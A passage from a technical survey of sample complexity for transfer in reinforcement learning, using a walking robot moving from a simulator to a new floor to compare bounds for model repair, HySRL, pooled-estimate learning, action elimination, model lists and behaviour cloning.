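By contrast, the simulation lemma guarantees that if the dynamics differ by at most α at every state-action pair, a policy that is optimal in the source loses at most αH(H − 1) in the target. When α is below ε/(H(H − 1)), the source policy is already ε-optimal in the target, so the learner needs no target samples. Lobel and Parr's sharper version of the lemma gives almost the same bound for such small α.

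| Horizon and accuracy | Old policy is good enough up to α = | Worst case costs as much as learning from scratch from α = |
|---|---|---|
| H = 20, ε = 0.02 | 0.000053 | 0.0024 |
| H = 20, ε = 0.002 | 0.0000053 | 0.00024 |
| H = 100, ε = 0.02 | 0.0000020 | 0.000096 |

Both thresholds are of order ε/H², but they differ by a factor of about 46, and neither result covers the values in between. Much of this gap probably comes from loose constants in the proof. In the hard problem of Qu and colleagues with H = 20 and ε = 0.02, even a policy that never picks a special command is good enough only for α up to about 0.00014.

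Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, closed the gap up to constant and logarithmic factors. Their learner knows a limit ν on the shift at every pair, where ν is on a scale twice as large as total variation distance. It has recordings from the source and can run K episodes in the target. They prove an upper and a lower bound on its worst-case shortfall. If the source recordings are unlimited and cover everything the best target policy does, but come from a policy that doesn't already favour the right commands, both bounds reduce to the order of

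min{ H√(SA/K), H²ν }.

The first term is the error of a learner that starts from scratch, and the second is the simulation lemma's bound on the error without any target data. In the worst case, combining source and target data improves on the smaller of the two by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

The first episodes in the target may therefore bring almost no progress. With H = 20 and a total variation distance of 0.0024, ν is 0.0048 and the second term is 1.9 steps. For the robot, the first term falls to that level only after about 11 million episodes. Until then, the learner's worst-case error is of the same order as it would be with the source data alone.

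A real change of floor almost certainly exceeds these thresholds. If lower friction turns one slip in a hundred into a fall at some posture, the distance there is already 0.01. So knowing that the simulator is "close" in this sense can't by itself guarantee that a real robot will need fewer samples.

### How much a worst-case bound rules out

These results are minimax lower bounds. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) defines such a bound by the worst case over every MDP in a class, so it doesn't depend on any particular one.

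Every algorithm has a hard target, but which target is hard depends on the algorithm, and any given target is easy for some algorithm. For example, an algorithm that always returns the best controller for one particular oily floor needs no samples on that floor and fails elsewhere. The theorem of Qu and colleagues implies that an engineer who knows only that the new floor is within α of the simulator can't guarantee success with substantially fewer samples than learning from scratch, though the actual floor may still be easy.

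The hard targets also depend on the accuracy ε that the engineer asks for. Qu and colleagues get the factor of 1/ε² by setting the advantage of each special command to γ = 48ε/H, so a smaller ε gives a different target with a smaller advantage, which is harder to detect.

Suppose instead that the target is fixed, and that the special commands in the same problem have an advantage of γ = 0.2, so the shift is 0.01 at each of their pairs. Finding all of them takes on the order of HSA/γ² transitions, or 2.5 million episodes for the robot, up to logarithms. The learner then has the best policy and needs no more samples, however small ε is. The formula H³SA/ε², by comparison, gives 100 billion episodes at ε = 0.02 and 10 trillion at ε = 0.002. The number of samples needed for the fixed target is still proportional to SA, though.

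Qu and colleagues consider the hard targets rare in practice, because the difference between two real environments doesn't usually depend on ε. They therefore study shifts that are either zero or at least some fixed size. Wu and colleagues object that real differences can take any size, with no clear separation between pairs that changed and pairs that didn't. Both points seem right. Lower friction probably changes most pairs by varying amounts, so some changes may be the size that is hardest to detect. But the lower bound requires a change of that size in nearly every posture, and the change must also determine which command is best there. Neither paper measures how often this happens on real robots.

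The hard problem is also unusual because all commands are equally good in the source, so every policy is optimal there and the robot learns nothing from training in the simulator. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that such ties are enough to make a source useless at high accuracy. Their learner knows the source completely, knows a limit on the shift, and can sample any state-action pair in the target. If all actions tie in every state of the source, the learner needs the same order of samples as one without the source. If the best action in each state is better than the others by a wide enough margin, the source's optimal policy stays optimal and the learner needs no target samples.

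But that margin is large. With an effective horizon of 20 steps and a total variation distance of up to 0.005, the method can rule out an action only if it is worth about 8 steps less than the best one, out of a maximum of 20. A bad command that the robot can correct at the next step loses far less than that. Near a fall, the simulator may rule out most commands, but in ordinary postures it will probably rule out few.

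Feng and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a simulated sailing task. One learner started with the optimal action values of a similar source, and another started from scratch. The first did better at the beginning, but both needed the same number of samples to reach high rewards. The experiment covered only one pair of environments, chosen to illustrate the worst case.

Lower bounds for a particular problem are more informative for an engineer than bounds for the whole class. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rates that replace SA with a sum over state-action pairs. Each pair counts for more if policies can reach it often and if its action is hard to tell from the best one. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, by this measure, many MDPs need far fewer samples than the worst-case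 bounds suggest. Finding the hidden gate would still take many samples, because the robot can reach every segment of the wall and all but one look equally bad.

It is easier to see which source data are useful in a bandit, which has only one step. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (2024) proves that without any limit on the difference between source and target, no learner that uses the source data can outperform a standard algorithm that ignores them. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known limit for each action and measures the total reward a learner loses over a long run. Its guarantee improves on the standard one only for actions whose average reward in the source, plus that limit, is below the best action's average reward in the target. If the best command on the new floor succeeds with probability 0.8 and the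 limit is 0.1, source data help the learner dismiss a command that succeeded with probability 0.6 in the simulator. For a command that succeeded with probability 0.75, the guarantee is the same as without source data.

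## What knowledge about the change reduces the samples needed?

The lower bounds so far allow any change that fits a loose description, such as "one wrong pair" or "at most α everywhere". An engineer often knows more, for example that the simulator is right almost everywhere, or that the new floor is one of a dozen the robot has walked on before. Several algorithms use such knowledge to provably reduce the number of samples needed. Each replaces SA, wholly or partly, with a smaller count, but in return gives up some accuracy, needs additional data or makes stronger assumptions.

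### A few wrong pairs in an optimistic simulator

A simulator that includes a wall's real gate along with false ones stays useful after every correction. Jiang formalizes this idea. Let X be the set of state-action pairs where the simulator is wrong. The simulator is "always optimistic" if, after the true transition probabilities are substituted on any subset of X, its optimal value is at least as high as the real environment's.

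Under this condition the learner doesn't have to search for the wrong pairs, because the simulator's own best policy leads to them:

1. Compute the best policy for the current model and run it in the target for enough episodes to measure its value.
2. If the measured value falls short of the model's prediction by no more than 0.7ε, return the policy.
3. Otherwise, keep running the same policy until some state-action pair reaches n recorded visits for the first time.
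4. Replace the model's transition probabilities at that pair with the observed frequencies, and go back to step 1.

If the test in step 2 fails, the model overestimates the policy's value by more than ε/2. Only wrong pairs that the learner hasn't yet repaired can cause an error that large, so the policy must visit such pairs at least ε/10 times per episode on average. Every failed policy therefore produces data on pairs that still need repair. If each of the |X| wrong pairs needs n visits, about 10n|X|/ε episodes are enough.

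S would normally come back in the choice of n, since estimating a distribution over 10,000 next postures takes a number of visits that grows with 10,000. Jiang avoids this by asking only that the expected future value after each repaired pair is right. It has to be right for the optimal value function of every partly repaired model, and there are at most 2^|X| of those. The union bound from the ERM proof then applies to this list of value functions, and its logarithm is proportional to |X|. The result, for a total reward of at most 1 and up to logarithmic factors, is

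|X| · (|X| + log(1/δ)) · H⁴ / ε³

episodes, with no S or A even inside the logarithms.

For ten wrong pairs, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes. SA/ε² is larger only if there are more than about 2 × 10⁸ state-action pairs. The robot has 100,000, or 2 million if the same posture at different steps counts as different states, as in Jiang's analysis. Describing the posture with six quantities instead of four would bring the robot to that threshold.

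The definition of a wrong pair is also strict. A pair counts as wrong if its total variation distance exceeds ε/(10H²), which is 0.000025 for the robot. Jiang relaxes this in a second version of the theorem, which counts a pair only if the error changes the expected future value by more than that amount. A floor that shifts the robot's next posture by one bin would then add nothing to X wherever the two postures are equally good.

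Most simulators don't let the user change individual transition probabilities, so Jiang gives another algorithm that leaves the simulator as it is. When real data contradict the simulator at some pair, the learner ends every later simulated episode that reaches this pair, with no further reward, so the best simulated policy avoids it. The bound has H² in place of H⁴. In the robot example it gives about 52 million episodes, roughly a quarter of the 200 million that HSA/ε² gives. Most of this advantage disappears if a command behaves differently in one posture at all twenty steps, because that counts as twenty wrong pairs, and with |X| = 20 the bound is about 184 million.

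Avoiding state-action pairs that the simulator gets wrong can also reduce reward. Suppose the simulator has the gate in the right place but wrongly moves the robot straight to the reward when it passes through. Correcting this error lets the robot keep using the gate, while avoiding the pair blocks its only route to the reward and makes the guarantee vacuous.

When the simulator isn't always optimistic, the guarantee for model repair weakens gradually. The learner gets within ε of the lowest optimal value among all partly repaired models. If the simulator blocks the best gate but correctly shows a smaller reward elsewhere, the learner is still guaranteed the smaller reward. A simulated floor with more grip than the real one probably has a higher optimal value, but checking every partial repair requires knowing the real floor.

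The learner also has to alternate between the simulator and the target. Jiang proves that if the learner chooses what to record without using the simulator, no algorithm can reach a polynomial bound in |X|, H and 1/ε, even when the simulator is always optimistic. The proof returns to the bandit and, for each pair of arms, constructs a model in which those two arms are better than the rest. If data recorded without the model were enough, the learner could reuse the same data with every model to compare all pairs of arms, and so find the best of A arms from a number of trials proportional to log A. This contradicts the lower bound of A/ε². An engineer who records data on the oil without consulting the simulator, and then corrects the simulator once, is therefore not covered by this guarantee.

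### Changes that are either absent or large

Another way to use a mostly correct source is to find the changed pairs first. Qu and colleagues do this for shifts that are either zero or at least β in total variation distance. They also assume that for every pair some policy reaches it, at some step, with probability at least σ. Their algorithm, HySRL, receives β and σ as inputs and proceeds as follows:

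1. Explore the target without regard to reward, always heading for pairs with too little data, until the estimated transition probabilities at every pair are within β/4 of the truth.
2. Compare these estimates with those from the source data, and mark a pair as changed if the two differ by more than β/2.
3. Run an optimistic algorithm similar to UCBVI, with bonuses based on target data at the marked pairs and on source data everywhere else, until an upper bound on the policy's shortfall drops to ε.

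With source estimates that are also within β/4 of the truth, the estimates differ by at most β/2 at an unchanged pair and by at least β/2 at a changed one. The marked set is then, with high probability, exactly the set B of changed pairs. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of target transitions is of order

min{ H³SA/ε², H³|B|/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)² }.

The term with |B| is the number of samples needed to learn the changed pairs. The last term is the number needed to find them, and it contains S twice because the learner has to estimate every pair's whole distribution over next states. But it doesn't grow as ε shrinks, so it matters less at higher accuracy. When σβ is at most ε√(S/H), HySRL ignores the source data and learns from scratch, so it does no worse than an ordinary learner, up to logarithmic factors.

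The table applies the formula to the robot with 100 changed pairs out of 100,000 and σ = β = 0.5. ε is measured in steps of upright walking per episode, and the other entries are numbers of target transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| ε | Learning from scratch | Finding the changed pairs | Learning them | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 10¹² | 6.4 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁹ | none, source data discarded |
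| 0.005 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 6.4 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 times |
| 0.001 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ | 110 times |
| 0.0001 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.4 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 930 times |

HySRL uses the source data only when ε is below about 0.011 steps, which is far stricter than the two-step loss in the earlier examples. Even at ε = 0.001, where the source data reduces the samples needed 110-fold, a robot taking 50 steps a second would need about 4,600 years to collect them.

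The value σ = 0.5 is also optimistic. The near-fall posture that the robot reaches once in a thousand episodes would lower σ to 0.001 and multiply the number of samples needed to find the changes by 250,000. Wu and colleagues object that exploring every changed region may be impossible in large environments or those with dangerous states.

HySRL also needs on the order of H³/ε² + S/β² source samples for each state-action pair, which adds up to about as many transitions as learning the target from scratch. Qu and colleagues show that source data with fewer samples are still usable if the learner adds every undersampled pair to B and explores it in the target. With data from several source environments, the learner explores only the pairs whose dynamics differ from those in every source.

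HySRL was tested in a grid world with 16 states, four actions and episodes of 20 steps, where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The target had three absorbing states that the source lacked. With data from 100,000 source episodes, HySRL found the optimal policy using about a million target samples, while a strong online learner without source data converged more slowly. When β was wrongly set to 0.45 and its true value was between 0.05 and 0.4, HySRL lost little performance and still beat the online learner. These results are averages over five random seeds in a very small problem, and small problems suit this method. With 16 states, the rule for discarding source data compares σβ with 0.9ε, whereas for the robot it compares σβ with 22ε.

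### A limit on the change at each pair

Wu and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their learner needs only the upper limit ν on the shift, which can take a different value ν(s, a) at each state-action pair. (A limit of ν = 0.01 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.005.) For example, an engineer who believes friction matters only when a foot pushes sideways could set small limits for all other pairs.

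During exploration, the learner keeps two optimistic value estimates for each state-action pair. One uses only target data, with the usual bonus for uncertainty. The other pools target and source data, which shrinks this bonus, but adds Hν(s, a) times the share of source data in the pool to allow for the shift. With high probability both estimates are at least as high as the true optimal value, so the learner can safely use the smaller one, which wastes less exploration.

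Suppose a state-action pair has 10,000 source visits and 100 target visits, and the future reward after it has a standard deviation of 10 steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the uncertainty from target data alone is 10/√100 = 1 step. Pooling reduces this to 0.1 but adds an allowance for the shift. If ν = 0.01, the allowance is 0.2 and the total is 0.3, so the learner uses the pooled estimate. If ν = 0.1, the allowance is 2 steps, so the learner uses the target data alone. With ν = 0.01 and 10,000 target visits, the total is 0.1 for target data alone and 0.17 for the pooled estimate, so the learner no longer uses the source data.

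After the last episode, the learner computes the policy it returns from pessimistic estimates, as PEVI-ADV does. Again there is one from target data and one from the pool, and it takes the larger of the two. After K target episodes and N source episodes, the shortfall is at most of order

H · min{ √(SA/K), Hν + √(S/(N/C + K/A)) },

where ν is now the largest of the limits. C is the concentrability, except that it compares the best policy's visits in the target with the recordings' visits in the source. It therefore grows both when the recorded policy was poor and when the floor has changed. Within the second square root, a source episode counts as much as A/C target episodes.

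Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, with the smaller of C and A in place of A, so the two bounds match up to constants and logarithms when C is at least A. As with unlimited recordings, the second expression can fall below two steps only if ν is below 0.005, and in that case the old policy is already good enough.

Their other bound for the returned policy is more favourable, because it takes into account how much wrong commands cost. Let Δ be the smallest loss in value from choosing a command that isn't the best once and acting optimally afterwards. Up to constants, an ε-optimal policy takes

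A · [ H³S/(εΔ) − (N/C) · (1 − H²ν/Δ) ]

target episodes, where a negative factor in the round brackets counts as zero, and so does a negative total. The logarithms in the first term are also left out here. Each source episode therefore replaces (A/C)(1 − H²ν/Δ) target episodes. If every wrong command costs the robot at least one step, C is 2 and ν is 0.001, a source episode replaces three target episodes. If ν is 0.0025, it replaces none.

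The lower bound has ν/Δ where the upper bound has H²ν/Δ. Wu and colleagues describe the two as equal up to factors of H, but for the robot H² is 400. With Δ = 1, source data provably help when ν is below 0.0025, and the lower bound doesn't rule out help for ν up to 1. Most real changes of floor probably lie between those two values, so the theory doesn't show whether source data would help with them.

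To save samples, the learner needs to know some limit on the shift. Wu and colleagues point out that this result for bandits carries over to MDPs, since a bandit is an MDP with one step. Saving samples requires the learner to skip testing some action because it did badly in the source. If the shift could be of any size, that action might be the best one in the target, and the learner couldn't find out without trying it.

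An engineer who doesn't know the limit can let the learner guess it. Wu and colleagues run many copies of the exploration bonus with different guesses, and give more episodes to the guesses that have earned more reward. When the shift is large, their bound on the total reward lost during learning is H√(SA) times as large as that of a learner without source data, a factor of about 6,300 for the robot. They leave open whether some method could use source data with an unknown shift and never do worse than ordinary online learning.

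Their experiments use the same 16-state grid world. A move succeeds with probability 0.95 in the target and 0.75, 0.45 or 0.25 in the sources. The method with two estimates lost less reward than online learning at every level of shift, while a learner that always relied on source-based estimates did badly when the shift was large. When the goal was to return a good policy, pooling 1,000 source episodes without allowing for the shift made the result much worse. The gains are evidence for the method more than for the theorems, because the bonuses in these runs had a scale of 0.01, far smaller than the proofs require, and shifts this large are outside the range where the bounds for the returned policy imply any gain.

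### Commands that the simulator can rule out

A limit on the shift can also shorten the list of commands before the robot takes a single step on the new floor. For the learner that Feng and colleagues study, which knows the source completely, let β be the limit on the shift at every pair (on the same scale as ν, and unrelated to the β of HySRL). Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Solve the source model to get the optimal value of every command in every state.
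2. Delete every command whose source value is too far below the best one in the same state.
3. Run any near-optimal learning algorithm in the target with the commands that remain.

With a discount factor γ, the optimal value of a command can differ between source and target by at most β/(1 − γ)². In the worst case the best command has lost that much and its rival has gained as much, so the learner can delete a command if it is worse by more than twice this amount. (The exact threshold is slightly lower, because an ε-optimal policy may settle for a slightly worse command.) The commands left over are the potentially optimal ones. If there are N of them across all states, the learner needs of order

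N · log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

queries, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the same expression with SA.

Suppose the simulator rules out nine of ten commands in each of the robot's 2,000 near-fall postures and none in its 8,000 ordinary postures. N is then 82,000, and for an effective horizon of 20 steps and a loss of two steps, the number of queries falls from 200 million to 164 million.

Feng and colleagues also show which commands the learner must test. In their hard problem, the shift can lower the best command's success probability by β/2 and raise a rival's by β/2. The learner must sample each rival that could overtake the best command this way. With β = 0.01, an effective horizon of 20 steps and a best value close to the maximum of 20, these are the commands whose values are within about 3 steps of the best. The learner can safely delete commands beyond the margin of about 8 steps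 mentioned earlier. The theory does not settle whether it must test commands between 3 and 8 steps from the best, unless no simulator values fall in that range.

Deleting commands has much the same effect as raising the simulator's values by the limit on the shift and starting from those.

### A short list of possible environments

None of these methods assumes any connection between the change at one pair and the change at another. If the target must be one of a few environments that the learner already has models of, a single trial can be evidence about all pairs at once. Tirinzoni, Poiani and Restelli (2020), in *Sequential Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use this to choose the trials. Their algorithm, PTUM, has a list of approximate models, a limit on the models' error, and a generative model of the target. It repeats four steps:

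1. Estimate the target's rewards and transition probabilities from the samples so far.
2. Remove every model from the list whose predictions lie outside the confidence intervals around these estimates.
3. If the best policy of some remaining model is close enough to optimal in all the remaining models, return it.
4. Otherwise, query the state-action pair that best separates two remaining models, meaning the one where their predictions differ most compared with the noise.

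Step 3 allows the learner to stop before it knows which environment it is in. If wet vinyl and wet tile require the same way of walking, the learner doesn't need to tell them apart.

Let Γ be the smallest gap between the target and any other model on the list, where the gap between two models is their largest difference in reward or in expected future value at any pair. The number of queries is of order

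min{SA, number of models} · log(1/δ) / (max{Γ², ε²}(1 − γ)⁴),

up to logarithmic factors. For twelve floors, an effective horizon of 20 steps and ε = 2 steps, with Γ no larger than ε, this is 480,000 queries, compared with 200 million from scratch. The theorem hides large factors (its constant alone is 128), so the real advantage could be smaller. But adding a fifth posture quantity changes the count only through a logarithm. And if the floors differ clearly, so that Γ is larger than ε, asking for more accuracy doesn't raise it at all.

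In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of models, not its logarithm, because each query may separate only one model from the rest, even though a query can provide evidence about every model on the list. For example, if 1,000 grid worlds differ in which segment of the wall contains the gate, each segment the learner tests rules out one model. Easy cases take only a few queries. If one command makes the robot slip with probability 0.1 on vinyl and 0.5 on oil, a few dozen trials of that command are enough to tell the two apart.

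However, the models have to be very accurate. PTUM uses its list only if the error in expected future value is below ε(1 − γ)/(4(1 + γ)). For ε = 2 steps, this is about 0.013 steps out of 20. Otherwise it runs an ordinary learning algorithm, so a poor list does no harm as long as the stated limit on its error is correct. Based on the lower bound of Feng and colleagues, Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that a requirement of this order is close to necessary in the worst case. If the models themselves come from earlier tasks, the learner has to see on the order of 1/ε² tasks before PTUM begins to use them.

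One experiment tested PTUM in a 12-by-12 grid with two rooms and a door in the wall between them. The twelve possible tasks had different doors and goals, and the learners knew all twelve models. Each query counted as a whole episode with the lowest possible reward. PTUM and PEL, an older method that also eliminates models but always acts optimistically, both found the optimal policy within very few episodes. A learner that used the earlier tasks only to set optimistic starting values walked up to the wall and then took a long time to find the door.

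Tirinzoni and colleagues then removed the wall and added goals with different rewards. Some goals gave high rewards in every task, so visiting them revealed little about which task the learner was in. PEL and the learner with optimistic starting values went straight to these goals and earned high rewards early. PTUM sampled the goals whose rewards varied between tasks and reached the optimal policy much sooner. An optimistic learner gathers useful evidence only when the places where it expects high rewards are also the places where the tasks differ.

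PTUM needs a generative model, which a real floor doesn't provide. Liu, Guo and Brunskill (2016), in *PAC Continuous State Online Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Identification*, had already obtained a similar reduction in samples for online learning with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Their algorithm, COMRLI, is given a long series of tasks, each from one of a few clusters. It explores the early tasks thoroughly and groups those with similar optimal value functions. For each later task, it goes to a state-action pair where two clusters have different values, runs both clusters' policies from there several times, and discards at least one cluster. It repeats this until one cluster is left, then uses all the data from that cluster.

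With continuous states there is no SA to count. Its place is taken by the covering number, the number of small patches it takes to cover all states and actions. In COMRLI the early tasks still need a number of steps proportional to a covering number, but identifying a later task takes only of order

C²DV²/Γ²

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here C is the number of clusters, V the largest possible value, D the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any region of states to any other, and Γ the smallest gap between two clusters' optimal values at the pair where they differ most. For three floors, V = 20, Γ = 2, D = 50 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 750,000 steps with its logarithms but without its constants. That is some four hours of walking, whatever the number of posture quantities, provided that they leave D and Γ as they are.

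The conditions are demanding. The optimal values must vary smoothly between neighbouring states, the learner must know an upper limit on C and a lower limit on Γ, and each early task must last long enough for a full exploration. The strongest condition, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot can get from any state to any other. A robot that falls and can't get up violates it, unless someone sets it upright.

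The experiments with COMRLI used a simulated mass on a spring, in three versions that differed in mass, stiffness and damping. Each run had 50 tasks, with the first 15 used for exploration. COMRLI earned slightly less reward than a learner that treated every task as new in those 15 tasks, and much more in the other 35. In the later tasks it also did better than PG-ELLA, a multitask method that was given each task's version and 5,000 episodes per task instead of 100. The simulation had no randomness, though, and the three versions had clearly different optimal values, so identifying the version was easier than it would be on real floors.

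### What each count measures

Some of the counts that replace SA describe the change itself, some describe the source's values, and others describe the set of possible target environments. Lower friction is a useful case for comparing them because it changes nearly every transition a little.

| Method | What the learner must know | What replaces SA | If friction changes every pair a little |
|---|---|---|---|
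| Model repair, Jiang | The number of wrong pairs, and that the model is always optimistic | The wrong pairs, squared | Worse than learning from scratch |
| HySRL, Qu and colleagues | The smallest possible change, and how reachable each pair is | The changed pairs, plus a fixed cost with S²A | Its assumption of no small changes fails |
| Two estimates, Wu and colleagues | The largest possible change at each pair | SA, less a credit for source episodes | Saves only if changes are tiny compared with the cost of a wrong command |
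| Deleting commands, Feng and colleagues | The largest possible change anywhere | The commands that might be optimal | Saves only where commands differ widely in value |
| List of models, Tirinzoni and colleagues | Accurate models, one of which fits the target | The number of models | Saves if the new floor is on the list |

The methods in the first four rows treat both the states and the change as tabular. A learner that slips in one posture therefore gains no information about the next, even though a single friction coefficient may explain both. Only the list of models lets the learner use that connection.

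An engineer could build such a list by simulating many values of friction between 0.1 and 1.2. Suppose a change of 0.1 in friction can shift the expected future value by one step. To keep some model on the list within 0.013 steps of the truth, the values must be about 0.0026 apart, which requires about 430 simulators. The bound for PTUM is then about 17 million queries, still less than a tenth of the number needed to learn from scratch. If the robot's payload is also unknown and needs an equally fine grid, the list grows to about 185,000 models, which is more than the robot's 100,000 state-action pairs and eliminates the saving.

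## Does imitating the source give a supervised-learning guarantee?

An engineer who can't list every possible floor could skip identifying the floor and just make the robot move on it as it moved in the simulator, whatever commands that takes. Joshi and Chowdhary's transfer method, Adapt-to-Learn, is built on this idea, and its guarantee contains neither S nor A. According to their theorem, the number of target trajectories grows only with log|Π|, as the number of labelled postures does in supervised learning.

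### Copying the motion instead of the commands

A command that produced a steady step in the simulator may make the robot slip on oil, so copying the old controller's commands can fail where copying its motion would work. For this reason, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, reward a learner for the states it reaches and not for its actions.

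At each step in the target, Adapt-to-Learn does the following:

1. Reset the source simulator to the robot's current posture.
2. Run the old controller there for one step. The resulting posture is the one the robot should reach.
3. Let the new policy choose a command on the real floor.
4. Reward the robot for landing near the simulated posture. The reward is a log-likelihood, so it is higher when the simulator considers the robot's actual landing posture more probable.

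A weight β mixes this tracking reward with the task reward. With β = 1 the robot learns only to track the simulator, and with β = 0 the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. The source simulator must be able to restart in any state, but these restarts use no target samples.

The tracking reward helps because it comes at every step. Suppose new motors scramble the meaning of the ten commands, differently at each of the twenty steps, and the task rewards only a perfect episode. With the task reward alone, the learner faces 10²⁰ possible sequences. If the motion is deterministic and the simulator shows which posture should come next, the learner can check each command immediately. It makes at most nine mistakes per step, so at most 180 episodes fail before it finds the whole sequence.

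The saving is smaller when the robot passes through many postures. If the motors scramble the commands separately in each of the 10,000 postures, the learner may fail nine times in each, or 90,000 times in total, which is nearly SA.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the policy in Π with the best measured tracking reward over n target trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true tracking reward is within ε of the best in Π if

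n ≥ 2/(ε²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|Π|/δ),

where γ is the discount factor.

The proof is the ERM argument with a whole trajectory as the data item. Joshi and Chowdhary assume that each step's tracking reward is between 0 and 1, so the discounted total is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). They also assume uniform convergence, and they get the number of trajectories from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. If we measure ε as a share of the largest possible total, the discount factor drops out and the formula is the same as the one for labelled postures. For a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the range, it again gives 3,500, now counting trajectories.

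This is an upper bound on the sample complexity, although Joshi and Chowdhary call it a lower bound. It gives a sufficient number of trajectories but doesn't show that any learner needs that many.

The formula requires a large number of trajectories for the networks they trained. Their policy has 10,530 weights, so at 32 bits per weight there are 2^336,960 possible networks, with a natural logarithm of about 234,000. With their γ of 0.995, the guarantee for ε = 1 requires about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ trajectories. An error of 1 is strict, because the total can be as high as 200, but even an error of 20 requires 47 million trajectories.

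### What the proof takes for granted

More seriously, the proof treats the trajectories as drawn from the same fixed distribution for every candidate, although each candidate produces its own distribution in the target environment.

The formula fails even on a one-step problem. Take the earlier bandit in which the old command succeeds half the time, and let "success" mean landing in the posture that the simulator shows. Give the robot 1,000 commands instead of ten, and let Π contain the 1,000 policies that always give the same command. To be right with probability 0.95, a learner must still try each of the other 999 commands about 33 times, for a total of about 33,000 trials. The formula, with ε = 0.1 and no future steps to discount, gives about 2,100. Every reward lies between 0 and 1 and tracking is the only objective, so the failure comes entirely from reusing trajectories across candidates.

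Random commands would fix the proof but require A^H episodes in the target. Trajectory trees would also fix it but require resets in the target, and resets in the source simulator can't replace those.

The assumption that rewards are bounded also fails, because a log-likelihood has no lower limit. If the simulator predicts the next posture with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one bin, landing five bins from the peak scores 12.5 below it. In a tabular simulator, a posture with probability zero scores minus infinity. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to such rewards. Clipping the reward at some minimum would fix this, but the guarantee would then apply to the clipped reward.

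Finally, the theorem covers only β = 1 and gives no guarantee about the task reward. A robot that tracks the simulator well may still earn little reward on the new floor, because the motion that was best in the simulator may not be best there.

### Tests on simulated robots

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. In them, Adapt-to-Learn improved faster than both the warm-started learner and the one that started from random weights. Joshi and Chowdhary used the physics simulator MuJoCo for both source and target, and ran each learner five times. Besides testing the heavier cheetah on a slippery floor, they changed the friction or density of a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker.

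The comparison favours Adapt-to-Learn because it was the only learner that used the source simulator while training in the target. Part of its gain may therefore come from the extra information and not from how the method uses it. The sample is also small, with five runs on three robots.

The most informative case is a crippled cheetah, which can't reproduce the healthy cheetah's gait. The method shifted from tracking the source towards exploring for the task reward. This flexibility is useful, but the theorem has no term for exploration, so it doesn't cover this behavior.

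### Recordings from an expert on the new floor

The kind of guarantee Joshi and Chowdhary wanted exists for a different problem. Suppose someone already has an expert controller that works on the oil, perhaps a skilled operator with a joystick, and records n episodes of postures and commands. The learner must do nearly as well as this expert without seeing any rewards. The postures in the recordings depend on the expert's commands, not the candidate policy's, so the same recordings can be used to test every candidate policy.

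The standard method is behaviour cloning, which chooses the candidate that best predicts the recorded commands. For a deterministic expert that belongs to a class of deterministic policies, the guarantee takes a few lines to derive:

1. Run a candidate and the expert from the same starting posture with the same luck. Until the candidate's command first differs from the expert's, both are in the same posture. If the total reward is at most 1, the candidate therefore loses at most the probability that they disagree anywhere in an episode.
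2. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in more than a share ε of episodes matches all n recordings with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn).
3. By the union bound, the chance that any such candidate survives is at most |Π|·exp(−εn). This is at most δ once n ≥ log(|Π|/δ)/ε.

For a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 168 episodes, or about a minute of walking. The number of episodes doesn't depend on S, A or H.

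For a long time, theorists thought that cloning was much worse than this over long episodes. The older analysis measured the share of individual commands that the learner gets wrong and then allowed each mistake to ruin all the remaining steps, which brings in an extra factor of H. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed that factor for general policy classes by comparing whole trajectories, as in step 1. Their learner maximises the joint probability of the recorded commands, which is also what language models do in training. With a total reward of at most R, its shortfall is at most

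8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

This gives 1,400 episodes for the example. The constant is larger than in the short derivation because the candidates may choose commands at random. The log-likelihoods are unbounded here too, so the analysis bounds the Hellinger distance (a relative of total variation distance) between the distributions of whole trajectories instead of averaging the log-likelihoods with Hoeffding's inequality.

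An expert that randomises its commands is harder to copy. In the worst case, the shortfall then shrinks as R·√(log|Π|/n), so the number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Foster and colleagues show that this slower rate matters only to the extent that the expert's random choices change its reward. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) still gives these two rates as current for finite classes that contain the expert. With rewards of up to 1 per step, they are H·log|Π|/n and H·√(log|Π|/n).

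In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues lengthened the episodes while holding the reward scale fixed. The shortfall stayed about the same for the walker and fell slightly in the game.

If the engineer rules out no policies, the number of episodes needed again depends on the number of states. When Π contains every deterministic policy that ignores the step number, log|Π| is S·log A, and the short formula gives about 230,000 episodes for the walking robot. If the policies may also depend on the step, the formula gives 4.6 million. Only the logarithm of A appears, because a recording shows the right command directly. But the learner can't know what to do in a posture until the expert has visited it.

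### When the demonstrations contain mistakes

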